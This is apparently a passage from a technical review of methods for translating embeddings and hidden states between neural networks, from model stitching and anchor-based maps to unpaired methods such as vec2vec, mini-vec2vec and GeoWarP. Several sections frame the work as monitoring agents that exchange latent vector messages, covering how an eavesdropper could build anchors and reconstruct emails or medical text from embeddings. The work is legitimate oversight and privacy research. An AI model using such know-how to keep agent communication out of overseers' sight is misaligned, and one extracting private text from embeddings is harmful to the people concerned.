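Networks that differed only in their random start had penalties of at most about 3% at every layer. Joining networks trained with labels to networks trained mostly without them gave penalties of up to 5%. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3%. The two measures can differ this much because a linear connector can undo a stretch like the one in run C of the three-word network and drop coordinates that the receiver doesn't need. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation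 would lower its CKA without removing any information.

The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, the first network improved. So a weaker model can sometimes use a stronger model's vectors, which is encouraging for a decoder whose own model is weaker than the sender's.

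### When the connector does the work

A low penalty might mean that the two networks already had similar representations, or that the connector learned to produce whatever the receiver needed. Bansal and colleagues tested the second possibility by using an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so their connectors could not produce what the receiver needed from just any input.

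This check turned out to be too weak. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy, although the two layers should be doing different jobs. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested whether a layer comes out as most similar to itself. With connectors trained on the task, it did so only 64% of the time in ResNets and 24% in vision transformers. They attribute this to the connectors producing vectors unlike any the receiver normally handles, which happen to trigger the right answers.

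Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained a sender to tell ten plain colors apart and used a connector to join it to a receiver trained only on gray handwritten digits. Each color stood for one digit, and the color images contained no digits. The combined network scored 100%, against 99% for the receiver on its usual digits. They then replaced the sender with noisy copies of ten random vectors, one per class, and a connector could also fit these to a digit classifier.

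At the last layer, this happens because a linear map can send any ten linearly independent vectors to any ten destinations, so a connector trained with labels can move the "red" cluster to wherever the receiver represents zeros. The labels supply the correspondence, and the sender only has to provide ten separate clusters. An untrained network doesn't sort its inputs into such clusters, which is probably why the earlier check didn't reveal the problem.

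Someone decoding machine messages could easily make the same mistake. They might train a connector until intercepted vectors make their own language model produce sensible text, even though the sense comes from the connector and the language model rather than the vectors. A safeguard is to test the connector on known messages that were not used to fit it, and to check that the output matches them in more detail than a broad category.

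Fitting the connector without using the task also helps. In direct matching, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and choose the connector that brings the sender's vectors closest to the receiver's. For a linear connector, this is ordinary least squares. Balogh and Jelasity found that under direct matching every layer was most similar to itself. Between separately trained ResNets, direct matching identified the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time, compared with 35% for task-trained connectors. For vision transformers, the figures were 25% and 10%. CKA reached only 35% on these models, so their neighboring layers may be hard to tell apart.

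Direct matching can penalize errors that don't affect the receiver's output and miss errors that do. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. Small mismatches at an early join grew as they passed through the receiver's remaining layers. The solution was to train the connector so that the receiver's final features matched those it normally produces for the same image. At the second of 24 layers, this gave 51.4% accuracy on a hard satellite-image task, compared with 25.1% for a connector trained on the task from scratch and 53.5% for SigLIP2 itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) trains the connector to reproduce the receiver's activity at every layer from the join to the one before the output.

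Mai and colleagues controlled for the connector's contribution by inserting an identical connector into each model alone. The joined models did better than either control, so the connector's extra capacity can't explain the whole result.

### Describing items by their anchors

Moschella and colleagues found a way to avoid training a connector for each pair of networks. They pick a set of anchors, items known in both spaces, and describe every other item by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

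r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

They call this list a relative representation. Each position in the list now corresponds to a particular anchor, the same one in both networks, rather than to an arbitrary axis.

Suppose the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the item is at (0.6, 0.8). The item has length 1 and the anchors lie along the axes, so its relative coordinates are also (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what happens when another network has the same three items in a distorted space.

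| | Original | Turned by 90° | First axis stretched by 2 | Shifted by (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first anchor | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| second anchor | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| item | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| relative coordinates | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.83, 0.55) | (0.89, 0.95) |

The method still works after the turn, as it does after any change that preserves cosines, but the stretch can cause errors. The item used to be closer to the second anchor and is now closer to the first, so a receiver that relied on the original coordinates could mistake it for something else. Centering both spaces removes the shift. Rescaling every axis to the same spread would undo a stretch along the axes, but not one along a diagonal.

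The method also discards information about length and, when there are too few anchors, about direction. Cosines ignore length, so an item at (3, 4) has the same relative coordinates as one at (0.6, 0.8). With only the first anchor, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would also have the same relative coordinate. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a few dozen anchors leave many such ambiguities.

### Swapping encoders without retraining

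Relative representations allow zero-shot stitching. Researchers first train the receiving half of a network on relative coordinates from one encoder (the half that turns inputs into vectors). They can then swap in a different encoder, compute its relative coordinates from the same anchors, and run the combined network without further training.

In one test, Moschella and colleagues used four language models, each trained on a different language. They trained a classifier on only the English model's vectors to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones, then tested it on the other three models' vectors for reviews in their own languages. For anchors, they used either English reviews paired with machine translations or matching Wikipedia sentences in different languages. The table gives F-scores, an accuracy measure scaled here from 0 to 100.

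| Encoder's language | Raw vectors | Anchors from translated reviews | Anchors from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Raw vectors from the other languages did about as well as guessing. With anchors, the English classifier classified Spanish reviews fairly well, even though it was trained without any Spanish. Anchors from an unrelated kind of text also worked, though scores fell by four points for Spanish and eight for French. The Japanese result is much weaker. Guessing between two options would score about 50, and the Japanese score with anchors exceeded that by well under half as much as the English encoder's score does.

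Telling good reviews from bad is also an easy task, and scores dropped more on finer distinctions. A classifier built for one vision transformer scored 92 on 20 broad categories with its own encoder, and between 77 and 84 with three image encoders it had not trained on. On the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, it scored 79 with its own encoder and between 31 and 48 with the other three. This looks like the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found in neighbor overlap.

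Matching worked better for single words. FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that assign a vector to each word, learned from different text. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 English words that both systems know and used 300 random ones as anchors. In relative coordinates, a word's nearest match in the other system was usually the word itself, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.94 or higher (1 would mean first place every time). Yet the two systems' lists of a word's ten nearest neighbors shared only 34–39% of their combined members. With enough anchors, a decoder can therefore identify individual items even when their neighborhoods match imperfectly.

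### Translating straight into the receiver's space

Relative coordinates are of no use to a model that never learned to read them. Most existing models expect their own vectors, so Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, used anchors to fit a map from one space directly to the other. Put the sender's anchor vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the receiver's in the same rows of Y. The best orthogonal map, a rotation or reflection, is the matrix R that minimizes

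‖XR − Y‖² subject to RᵀR = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, factors XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, and R is UVᵀ.

Runs A and B of the three-word network show how many anchors this takes. If dog is the only anchor, a rotation and a reflection both carry (4, 3) to (−3, 4). The rotation correctly puts jellyfish at (3, 4), but the reflection puts it at (−4.68, −1.76). Adding wolf as a second anchor rules out the reflection. In general, determining the map in d dimensions takes about d independent anchors, unless the decoder has other information. No rotation can undo the stretch in run C. An unrestricted linear map can, but it can also fit more of the noise in the anchors.

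Maiorca and colleagues tried several kinds of map, using about as many anchors as dimensions. They centered each space and scaled every coordinate to the same spread, then applied simple classifiers from one pretrained encoder to the translated vectors of another. The table shows the average accuracy for each kind of map, where an affine map is a linear map plus a shift.

| Task | Classifier's own encoder | Raw vectors | Relative coordinates | Orthogonal map | Affine map |
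|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Images, 100 categories | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Types of question | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The orthogonal map did about as well as the affine one, so after this preprocessing much of the difference between encoders amounts to a rotation, at least for classification. Relative coordinates are probably better than they look here, since they scored about 80 out of 100 on the same encyclopedia data in their original test, which used a different classifier and fewer encoders.

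Vectors can also be translated through relative coordinates. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) computes an item's relative coordinates in the sender's space, then rebuilds a vector in the receiver's space from the receiver's copies of the anchors. In the example above, the rotated network has its anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the relative coordinates (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6), which is where that network puts the item. Real anchors aren't at right angles, so this step requires a matrix inverse, which becomes unstable when many anchors are nearly alike. This method only requires relating each model to the anchors, whereas direct maps must be fitted separately for every pair of models. According to Maiorca's 2026 thesis, which brings this line of work together, classifiers given the translated vectors are 3 to 20 percentage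 points less accurate than they are with their own encoders.

### Getting by with fewer anchors

A Procrustes fit uses only the anchors, but the other vectors are also informative because a correct map should line up the overall shapes of the two spaces. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) builds a graph of which vectors are close together in each space, derives broad patterns of variation from it, and matches those patterns between the spaces. With 50 anchors or fewer, this clearly beat an orthogonal map fitted to the same anchors. However, the method is sensitive to how many patterns are included, and Maiorca says there's still no good way to choose that number without extensive trial and error.

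Another approach starts with a few anchors and uses them to guess more, refining the guesses over many rounds. Maiorca reports that this works about as well as using a full set of true anchors, but needs only about a tenth as many. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) combines anchors with the overall geometry, which helped in translating words that were not anchors. Its method can also align some pairs of networks without any anchors.

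More anchors are still useful when they are easy to get. Maiorca's thesis describes ASIF, which links an image encoder and a text encoder that were trained separately. It uses up to 1.6 million captioned pictures as anchors. ASIF lists a new picture's similarities to the anchor pictures and each candidate caption's similarities to the anchor captions, then picks the caption whose list best matches the picture's. It can compete with CLIP at labeling images while using a fraction of CLIP's training data, but it does worse than CLIP-style training that has plenty of data. Maiorca expects it to do poorly on inputs far from all of its anchors.

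In the thesis, Maiorca also responds to Smith and colleagues. He accepts that stitching can mislead when researchers train the connector directly on the task, but argues that most of the evidence in this line of work comes from zero-shot stitching or from comparing the geometry directly. This is a fair reply to the experiments with colors and noise, since a map fitted only to anchors isn't trained on the task and so can't learn shortcuts for it. The reply is less convincing where classification accuracy is the only evidence. Ten well-separated clusters can look much like any other ten, so even a rotation might line up classes that have little in common besides their labels. The word-matching test is harder to pass by accident because the map has to pick out one word among thousands.

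### Making anchors for a message

Someone who can feed known inputs to the sending model can make as many anchors as they want. They would run a few thousand ordinary sentences through it, record the vectors at the point where messages leave, run the same sentences through a model they understand, and fit a map between the two sets of vectors. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a plain linear fit would need roughly that many anchors, which is very little text. If the agents run on a model with public weights, anyone with suitable hardware can do this. If the system passes hidden states through an adapter or compressor before sending them, the anchors have to go through it too.

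Someone with enough pairs of sentences and vectors may not need convergence, because they could train a network to turn the sender's vectors directly into text without going through a second model's space. Similarity between models matters most when pairs are scarce, since it can let a simple map fitted to a few hundred pairs work on other messages too.

The choice of anchors would also matter. Replacing reviews with Wikipedia sentences was enough to lower the French score from 78.5 to 70.4, and agents in the middle of a long task may produce hidden states unlike those for either. Replaying the kind of work the agents do would give sensible anchors. For emergent codes, feeding in known inputs instead gives a list of inputs and the symbols sent for each. This list has no cosines to measure, so it is closer to a partial dictionary.

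Designers could also publish what exchanged vectors must mean before anyone trains the models that will send them, as Bagheri (2026) proposes in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*. In tests with very small networks, doing well at a task did not ensure that two networks could use each other's vectors, but training them toward the same published meanings let many networks do so without a connector fitted to each pair. If agents used such a protocol, the published meanings would also help an outside listener start decoding their messages.

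An eavesdropper has no paired examples to use as anchors if they have only the intercepted vectors and can neither run the sending network nor learn what any message was about.

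## How can vectors be translated between models with no paired examples?

Without paired examples, an eavesdropper has to infer the map from the shapes of the two sets of vectors. Researchers first tried this with single words. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) traces the idea to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that word vectors learned separately from two languages have similar layouts. Mikolov's team used a starter dictionary to fit a linear map between the two, but later methods dropped the dictionary. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an adversarial method by Lample and colleagues in which one part of the system adjusts the first language's vectors while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them apart from the second language's. The aim of training is that the discriminator can no longer reliably do this.

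Words are easier to align than whole texts because a vocabulary is a closed list, and most words on it have a counterpart in the other language. Word frequencies can also provide initial guesses at the matches. Two collections of documents, however, may have no texts in common, so a text's vector may have no exact counterpart.

Even with words, the search was unreliable. Dar mentions one method that restarted 500 times to get past bad starting points. Such searches can fail even when a linear map exists, according to *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which cites work by Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard on English word vectors made by different algorithms. The eavesdropper's situation is more like that case than like translation between languages, because only the model changes.

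### The parts of vec2vec

Jha and colleagues built vec2vec, the first system to translate embeddings of whole texts without pairs. It consists of five small neural networks. Input adapters A₁ and A₂ convert vectors from models 1 and 2 into a common format, a shared core T processes them, and output adapters B₁ and B₂ convert the result into either model's own format. Chaining these parts in different ways gives

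F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ (translate from model 1 to model 2)

F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ (translate from model 2 to model 1)

R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ (go through the core and return to model 1)

and a matching R₂ for model 2. Because there are no pairs, training can't compare a translation with the right answer. It minimizes four other losses, each of which rules out some bad translations that the others would allow.

The adversarial loss comes from discriminators trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. It keeps translations out of regions where the second model never places texts. Other discriminators, in the shared core, are trained to tell which model a vector came from. But this loss only concerns the set of vectors as a whole, so a translator could send texts about dogs to the region for taxes, and vice versa, and still produce a convincing set.

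The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between R₁(x) and x. It stops the core from discarding information needed to rebuild the original vector. The cycle-consistency loss is the squared distance between x and F₂(F₁(x)), which is the vector after translation to the other model's space and back. It stops the translator from merging different texts into one, since it could not separate them on the way back. Neither loss detects the swap of dogs and taxes, because a second swap on the return trip would undo the first.

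The pairwise-similarity loss, which the paper calls vector space preservation, deals with the swap. For a batch of B vectors it is

(1/B²) Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))²

with a matching term for the other direction. (The formula printed in the paper compares dot products from two batches of unrelated texts, which looks like a slip, since they have no reason to agree.) In the three-word network, a translator that swapped dog and jellyfish would turn the dog–wolf similarity of 0.96 into 0, and this loss would penalize it heavily. A swap that left every similarity unchanged would still get through.

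Adversarial training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran vec2vec from several random starts and kept the best result. In a test of how often it works, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data when the two encoders were built on the same pretrained network, or backbone, but only 3 of 15 did when the backbones differed. An eavesdropper with no pairs would also need some way to tell which runs had succeeded.

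When Jha and colleagues removed the pairwise-similarity loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the core, accuracy fell to 0.00. It also fell to 0.00 when they kept every part but didn't tune the settings. They take this as evidence that each part is critical. But if most runs of the complete method also fail, one failed run without a part is weak evidence that the part matters, so the experiment is persuasive only if they ran each version several times.

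### Mini-vec2vec, step by step

Dar suspected that the map between text encoders is close to a rotation, and that finding it doesn't require adversarial training. His algorithm, mini-vec2vec, uses only standard operations:

1. Center each set of vectors on its average and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each set separately into 20 clusters of nearby vectors, and average each cluster to get its center.
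3. Match the clusters across the two spaces by their similarities to one another.
4. Describe every vector by its cosine similarity to each matched center, which amounts to a relative representation with guessed anchors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times with fresh clusters, and join the results into one list of 600 numbers per vector.
6. For each vector in the first space, find the 50 vectors in the second space with the most similar lists, and average them. The vector and this average form a pseudo-pair.
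7. Fit an orthogonal map to the pseudo-pairs with the Procrustes method.
8. Refine the map.

The third step gives the algorithm its first information about what corresponds to what. For example, the known model's clusters might be about films, music and medicine, with similarities of 0.9 for films and music, 0.4 for films and medicine, and 0.2 for music and medicine. The unknown model might have clusters X, Y and Z, with similarities of 0.4 for X and Y, 0.9 for Y and Z, and 0.2 for X and Z. Each way of matching the clusters gives a total, found by multiplying each similarity in one space by the corresponding similarity in the other and adding up the products, with each pair of clusters counted once.

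| X | Y | Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | films | music | 0.16 + 0.81 + 0.04 = 1.01 |
| medicine | music | films | 0.08 + 0.81 + 0.08 = 0.97 |
| music | films | medicine | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.76 |
| films | music | medicine | 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.62 |
| music | medicine | films | 0.08 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.62 |
| films | medicine | music | 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.52 |

The top row is the correct matching because it pairs 0.9 with 0.9, 0.4 with 0.4 and 0.2 with 0.2. The second-best matching swaps films and music, the two most similar topics, and scores only 0.04 lower. That margin equals (0.4 − 0.2) × (0.4 − 0.2), the gap between the two smaller similarities in one space times the corresponding gap in the other. If the unknown model placed medicine slightly closer to music than to films, the second factor would be negative and the wrong matching would score higher.

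Three clusters have six possible matchings, but 20 have about 2.4 quintillion, too many to check one by one. Mini-vec2vec instead starts from a random matching and swaps two clusters whenever that raises the score. It does this from 30 random starts and keeps the highest-scoring result. Some of the matchings will still be wrong, so step 5 combines many of them. Correct matches reinforce each other, and errors that differ from one clustering to the next tend to cancel out.

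Averaging 50 neighbors in step 6 makes up for the lack of exact partners. For example, the first set may include a question about a mountain's height that the second set lacks. If the second set has several questions about other mountains, the average of their vectors should be near the missing vector.

Refinement starts with a rough map that puts most vectors in about the right region. The algorithm translates a sample of 10,000 vectors, pairs each translation's original vector with the average of the 50 real vectors nearest to the translation, fits a new map to these pairs, and moves the old map halfway toward it. Dar repeats this 50 to 100 times. A final correction sorts the first set into 500 clusters, translates their centers, and uses them as starting points for clustering the second set. For one pair of encoders, refinement raised the average cosine similarity between translated vectors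 and their true targets from 0.25 to 0.57.

### Accuracy and the conditions behind it

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on embeddings of passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each encoder embedded a different million passages. The main measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of translated vectors that lie closer to the correct target than to any other candidate. This table groups encoder pairs by backbone and compares the translated vectors with untranslated ones.

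| Test | Candidates | Top-1 with vec2vec | Top-1 without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders, same backbone | 8,192 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Text encoders, different backbones | 8,192 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Text encoders and CLIP | 8,192 | 0.00–0.72 | not comparable |
| Tweets, different backbones | 800 | 0.53–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Medical records, different backbones | 8,192 | 0.01–0.60 | 0.00 |

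The first row isn't evidence that translation works. Three of the five text encoders (GTE, E5 and Stella) build on BERT, an older language model, and one can find the right text by looking up GTE's vectors directly among E5's. They presumably started from similar weights, and further training didn't move their coordinates far apart. Translating between them could even reduce accuracy. On medical records, translating GTE's vectors into E5's space with vec2vec gave an accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.98 for leaving them unchanged.

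The second row is the main achievement because these encoders' vectors match no better than chance without translation, yet vec2vec finds the right text among thousands at least 82% of the time. It also worked between GTE and Qwen, a much larger and more recent encoder, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.88 among 1,024 candidates, although that translator took 20 days to train.

Cosine similarity alone would be misleading. Vectors translated from GTR (a T5-based encoder) to E5 had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with their targets. A standard matching method that Jha and colleagues ran for comparison also scored 0.83 but never picked the right text. Dar attributes this to a large component that all vectors from an encoder share, about 30% to 70% of their length, which makes even unrelated texts look similar until one subtracts it.

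Dar ran mini-vec2vec on the same 20 combinations of text encoders and got accuracies between 0.96 and 1.00. He took 60,000 sentences, kept 8,192 for the final test and split the rest between the encoders, so each embedded about 26,000 sentences that the other did not. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec usually takes between one and seven days on a graphics card. Dar copied vec2vec's scores from the original paper rather than running it again, so the comparison of accuracy is approximate, but the difference in running time is too large for that to matter.

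Mini-vec2vec also fails sometimes. On GTR and GTE, it often produced a worse map, with about 90% accuracy, until Dar raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30. An eavesdropper would have no test set for detecting the problem, though a map that is right 90% of the time would still be very useful.

The number of intercepted vectors matters more. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec with fewer GTE vectors while keeping all one million GTR vectors, since an eavesdropper could generate those with their own model. With 10,000 GTE vectors, accuracy was 0.01 and the correct text ranked about 1,460th of 8,192 on average. With 50,000, accuracy was 0.81. A busy system of agents might send 50,000 messages in a short time, but a single conversation would contain far fewer.

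### Reading text from translated vectors

Once a vector is in a familiar space, an eavesdropper can use tools built for that space. Jha and colleagues first tried to infer facts about the original texts by comparing translated vectors with embeddings of possible labels. For medical records, the labels were 2,673 disease descriptions, and a guess counted as correct if at least one of the ten nearest applied to the patient. When the two encoders had different backbones, this worked for 9–36% of records. Untranslated vectors gave 3–20%, while embedding the records and labels with the same encoder gave 76–100%. So translation recovered some medical information but lost most of what an encoder's own vectors reveal.

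They then tried to reconstruct the texts themselves, using an inverter that doesn't need separate training for each encoder. They applied it to 50 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and to 50 tweets, and asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best pairs of encoders, it answered yes for 80% of the emails and 67% of the tweets.

These percentages count the reconstructions that revealed any information about the original email, so 80% doesn't mean that the inverter recovered 80% of the text or that anyone could read 80% of the emails. One email said that an expense report was ready for approval, and the reconstruction began "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". Another, addressed to John, listed trades, and its reconstruction mentioned future transactions and "John G". In a company's email archive, a generic sentence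 about expenses could match by chance, so the score would be easier to interpret next to one for reconstructions of unrelated emails. Someone monitoring agents could use results like these to sort messages by subject and pick out a few names, but would rarely learn the exact instruction.

### How strong is the "strong" hypothesis?

Jha and colleagues conclude that the strong platonic representation hypothesis, their conjecture about networks with the same objective and type of data, holds in practice. Their experiments vary the architecture and the training data, but they fitted the translator to two sets of vectors randomly sampled from the same English collection. The sets therefore covered the same topics in nearly the same proportions, which makes the problem easier. If 5% of one set is about football, about 5% of the other is too, and both will probably form a football cluster.

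An eavesdropper may not be able to reproduce the sender's mix of topics. The tests on tweets and medical records only partly address this, because Jha and colleagues fitted the translator to two matching samples of Natural Questions before applying it to those texts. A harder test would be to fit the translator to one model's vectors for medical records and the other model's vectors for encyclopedia articles.

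The encoders also had similar objectives. Several of them learned by contrastive training, which pulls vectors for related texts together and spreads unrelated ones apart. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, offer a reason why this would help. They prove that if two contrastive encoders f and g both balance these two pressures optimally around a text x, then for any nearby text y

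‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≈ κ ‖g(x) − g(y)‖

where the constant κ depends on how strongly each encoder's training favors spreading out. The proof assumes that the related texts used in training vary equally in every direction around x, which real data will satisfy only roughly. In experiments with commercial and open encoders, short distances did agree closely, with correlations above 0.8 on one collection, while long distances were nearly uncorrelated. The agreement was much weaker for encoders trained in other ways.

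This seems to conflict with the success of mini-vec2vec, which relies on similarities between clusters that are far apart. One possible explanation is that each cluster center averages over a thousand vectors, so many differences between individual texts cancel out. Chen and colleagues also computed the correlations separately within narrow bands of distance, which tends to lower them because distances vary little within each band.

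CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, departs most clearly from the hypothesis's conditions, and accuracy with it was much lower and more erratic. Accuracy was 0.72 from CLIP to Granite but 0.00 from CLIP to GTE. The hypothesis doesn't cover this case, so these results show a limit of its scope rather than refute it. Hidden states from a language model trained to predict the next word also depart from the conditions, and many latent messages contain such states.

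In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried to run vec2vec under its original conditions and got poor results. They compared three methods on Natural Questions with ten pairs of encoders. Their error measure is the share of candidates that rank ahead of the correct one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average error was 0.41 for vec2vec, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec, and zero after rounding for their own method, GeoWarP. They averaged over random starts rather than keeping the best one because, they argued, nobody can identify the best one without pairs. That may explain much of the gap. If four runs in five stay at chance, as happened in Jha and colleagues' own test with different backbones, the average error would be about 0.4.

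The failure therefore counts much more against vec2vec as a tool than against the hypothesis. Two simpler methods, GeoWarP and mini-vec2vec, found nearly perfect maps between the same kinds of encoders. GeoWarP's map is orthogonal, and mini-vec2vec's is an average of orthogonal maps. The evidence for unpaired translation is now very good for English text encoders with matching samples of text.

### Matching images with text

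Matching images to text is harder, because an image model and a language model agree mainly on broad categories. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) began with ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. For each category, they averaged the image model's vectors for all the images and the language model's vectors for several phrases naming the category. They then looked for the pairing of image averages with text averages that best preserved the distances within each set.

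Ten categories can be matched in about 3.6 million ways, few enough to find the best matching for certain. With the vision model DINOv2, the best matching was right for 80% of the categories in one dataset and 100% in another, using a different language model for each. Guessing would give 10%. On one such problem, the best matching was always completely right, but two common approximate search methods settled on worse matchings and were right only 34% and 38% of the time.

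The results on larger problems are less impressive than they look. Schnaus and colleagues accurately matched some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the true pairing to choose categories that the two models represented alike, which an eavesdropper couldn't do. The matching also relied on knowing which images belonged together. When they had a clustering algorithm group the images instead, the best combination of models labeled 51% of the images correctly.

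GeoWarP, the 2026 method, handles individual images and captions. Like mini-vec2vec, it starts by matching clusters, but it uses a stronger solver. It then alternates between using the current map to pair 10,000 images with 10,000 captions so that their total similarity is as high as possible, and fitting a new orthogonal map to those pairs. The stronger solver made a large difference even for text. On one pair of text encoders, before any refinement, the error was 0.07 to 0.08 with mini-vec2vec's cluster matching and 0.000 with GeoWarP's.

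Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues tested GeoWarP, mini-vec2vec and vec2vec on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and made sure no photograph used for fitting had its own caption in the text set. Across 21 combinations of vision and language models, the average error was 0.154 for GeoWarP and 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec's was usually close to chance. Even with an error of 0.154, about 1,500 out of 10,000 captions rank ahead of the right one. GeoWarP's map typically found the right kind of scene but missed the details.

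This test also provides limited evidence about hidden states. In one case, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues replaced the embedding model with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, and averaged the vectors of the tokens it generated from each caption. Together with DINOv2, this gave an error of only 0.02. But the approach did much worse on long, detailed captions, and an average over many tokens is smoother than the sequence of separate states that an agent would send.

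They also took the images from COCO and the captions from a different collection, so there was no hidden pairing. The average error rose to 0.236, but most combinations of models did about as well as before. The rise came mainly from combinations using averaged Qwen tokens, which did similarly badly when the images and captions both came from the second collection. A mismatch between the two sets therefore need not reduce accuracy much, although this one was mild because both collections contain everyday photographs.

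GeoWarP's success depended strongly on how similar the two spaces already were. Across models from fields including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in its error. This supports the idea that similar geometry makes translation possible, but an eavesdropper couldn't use CKA to predict success, because computing it requires paired examples. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues also used the same approach to align brain-scan data from pairs of people, with an average error of 0.033. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports similar unpaired translation, though only for responses to visual material.

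### What a few pairs add

*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about images and text. Three unpaired methods, including one of the same general type as GeoWarP, did hardly better than chance at finding the right caption for a photograph. The paper argues that image and text models don't yet share enough geometry to be matched without pairs, and that a few anchors are necessary. GeoWarP's results suggest that part of the problem was the starting point, since methods of this type rarely recover from a bad one.

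Known pairs, or anchors, are still very valuable when they are available, and a surprisingly small number may be enough. Chen and colleagues tested this on two databases of embeddings from different text encoders, with 30% of the texts appearing in both. Their method starts from 15 known pairs and describes each vector by its distances to small groups of anchors. Many such groups vote on new pairs, and the pairs with the most votes become anchors for the next round. The method found between 80% and 96% of the shared texts, while an ordinary orthogonal map fitted to the same 15 pairs found at most 12%. An eavesdropper who learned what 15 messages meant, perhaps from what the agents did next, could start in a similar way, but the method only links items that appear in both collections, and most new messages would have no counterpart.

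### Pooling models, and when the best-scoring map is wrong

Yin and colleagues made unpaired matching of images and text much more reliable. They ran the same images through seven vision models, joined each image's seven vectors into one long vector, and compressed it. They did the same with captions and three text models. Combining models reduces the influence of each model's peculiarities, so the two combined spaces resembled each other more than any single vision model resembled any single text model. They fitted one map between the combined spaces and used it to derive a map for every pair of models.

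One study tested several methods on 21 pairs of models with five random starts each, and counted a run as a failure if its error exceeded 0.05.

| Method | Average error | Failed runs out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 |
| Pooled models | 0.010 | 0 |
| Orthogonal map fitted to true pairs | 0.004 | 0 |

Pooling also worked across languages. Yin and colleagues took 30,000 English and 30,000 Chinese sentences from different halves of a collection of TED talks and embedded them with five models per language. The resulting map picked the right Chinese sentence for an English one 89.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a map fitted to true pairs. This is an impressive result that extends the early work on word translation, although both halves again came from the same source and covered the same range of subjects.

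An eavesdropper could use only half of this method. They can run any text through as many of their own models as they like, but they have only one set of vectors from the sender. To pool the sender's side, they would need vectors for the same messages from several different models.

Yin and colleagues also propose a way to recognize a bad map without paired examples. They fit maps between many other pairs of models and check how often those maps produce the same matches as the map being tested. On COCO, this agreement separated good maps from bad ones better than the score that the search maximizes. However, the right cutoff varied between collections, and one chosen on COCO rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another set of images and captions.

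The method failed on radiology images with their captions and on molecules with their written descriptions, and pooling did no better than chance on either. A usable map did exist for the molecules, since fitting one to true pairs gave an error of 0.056. The corresponding error for radiology was 0.15. But when Yin and colleagues scored the maps by the criterion that the unpaired search uses, the useless maps scored higher than those fitted to true pairs, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

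## When does structure alone pick out the right translation?

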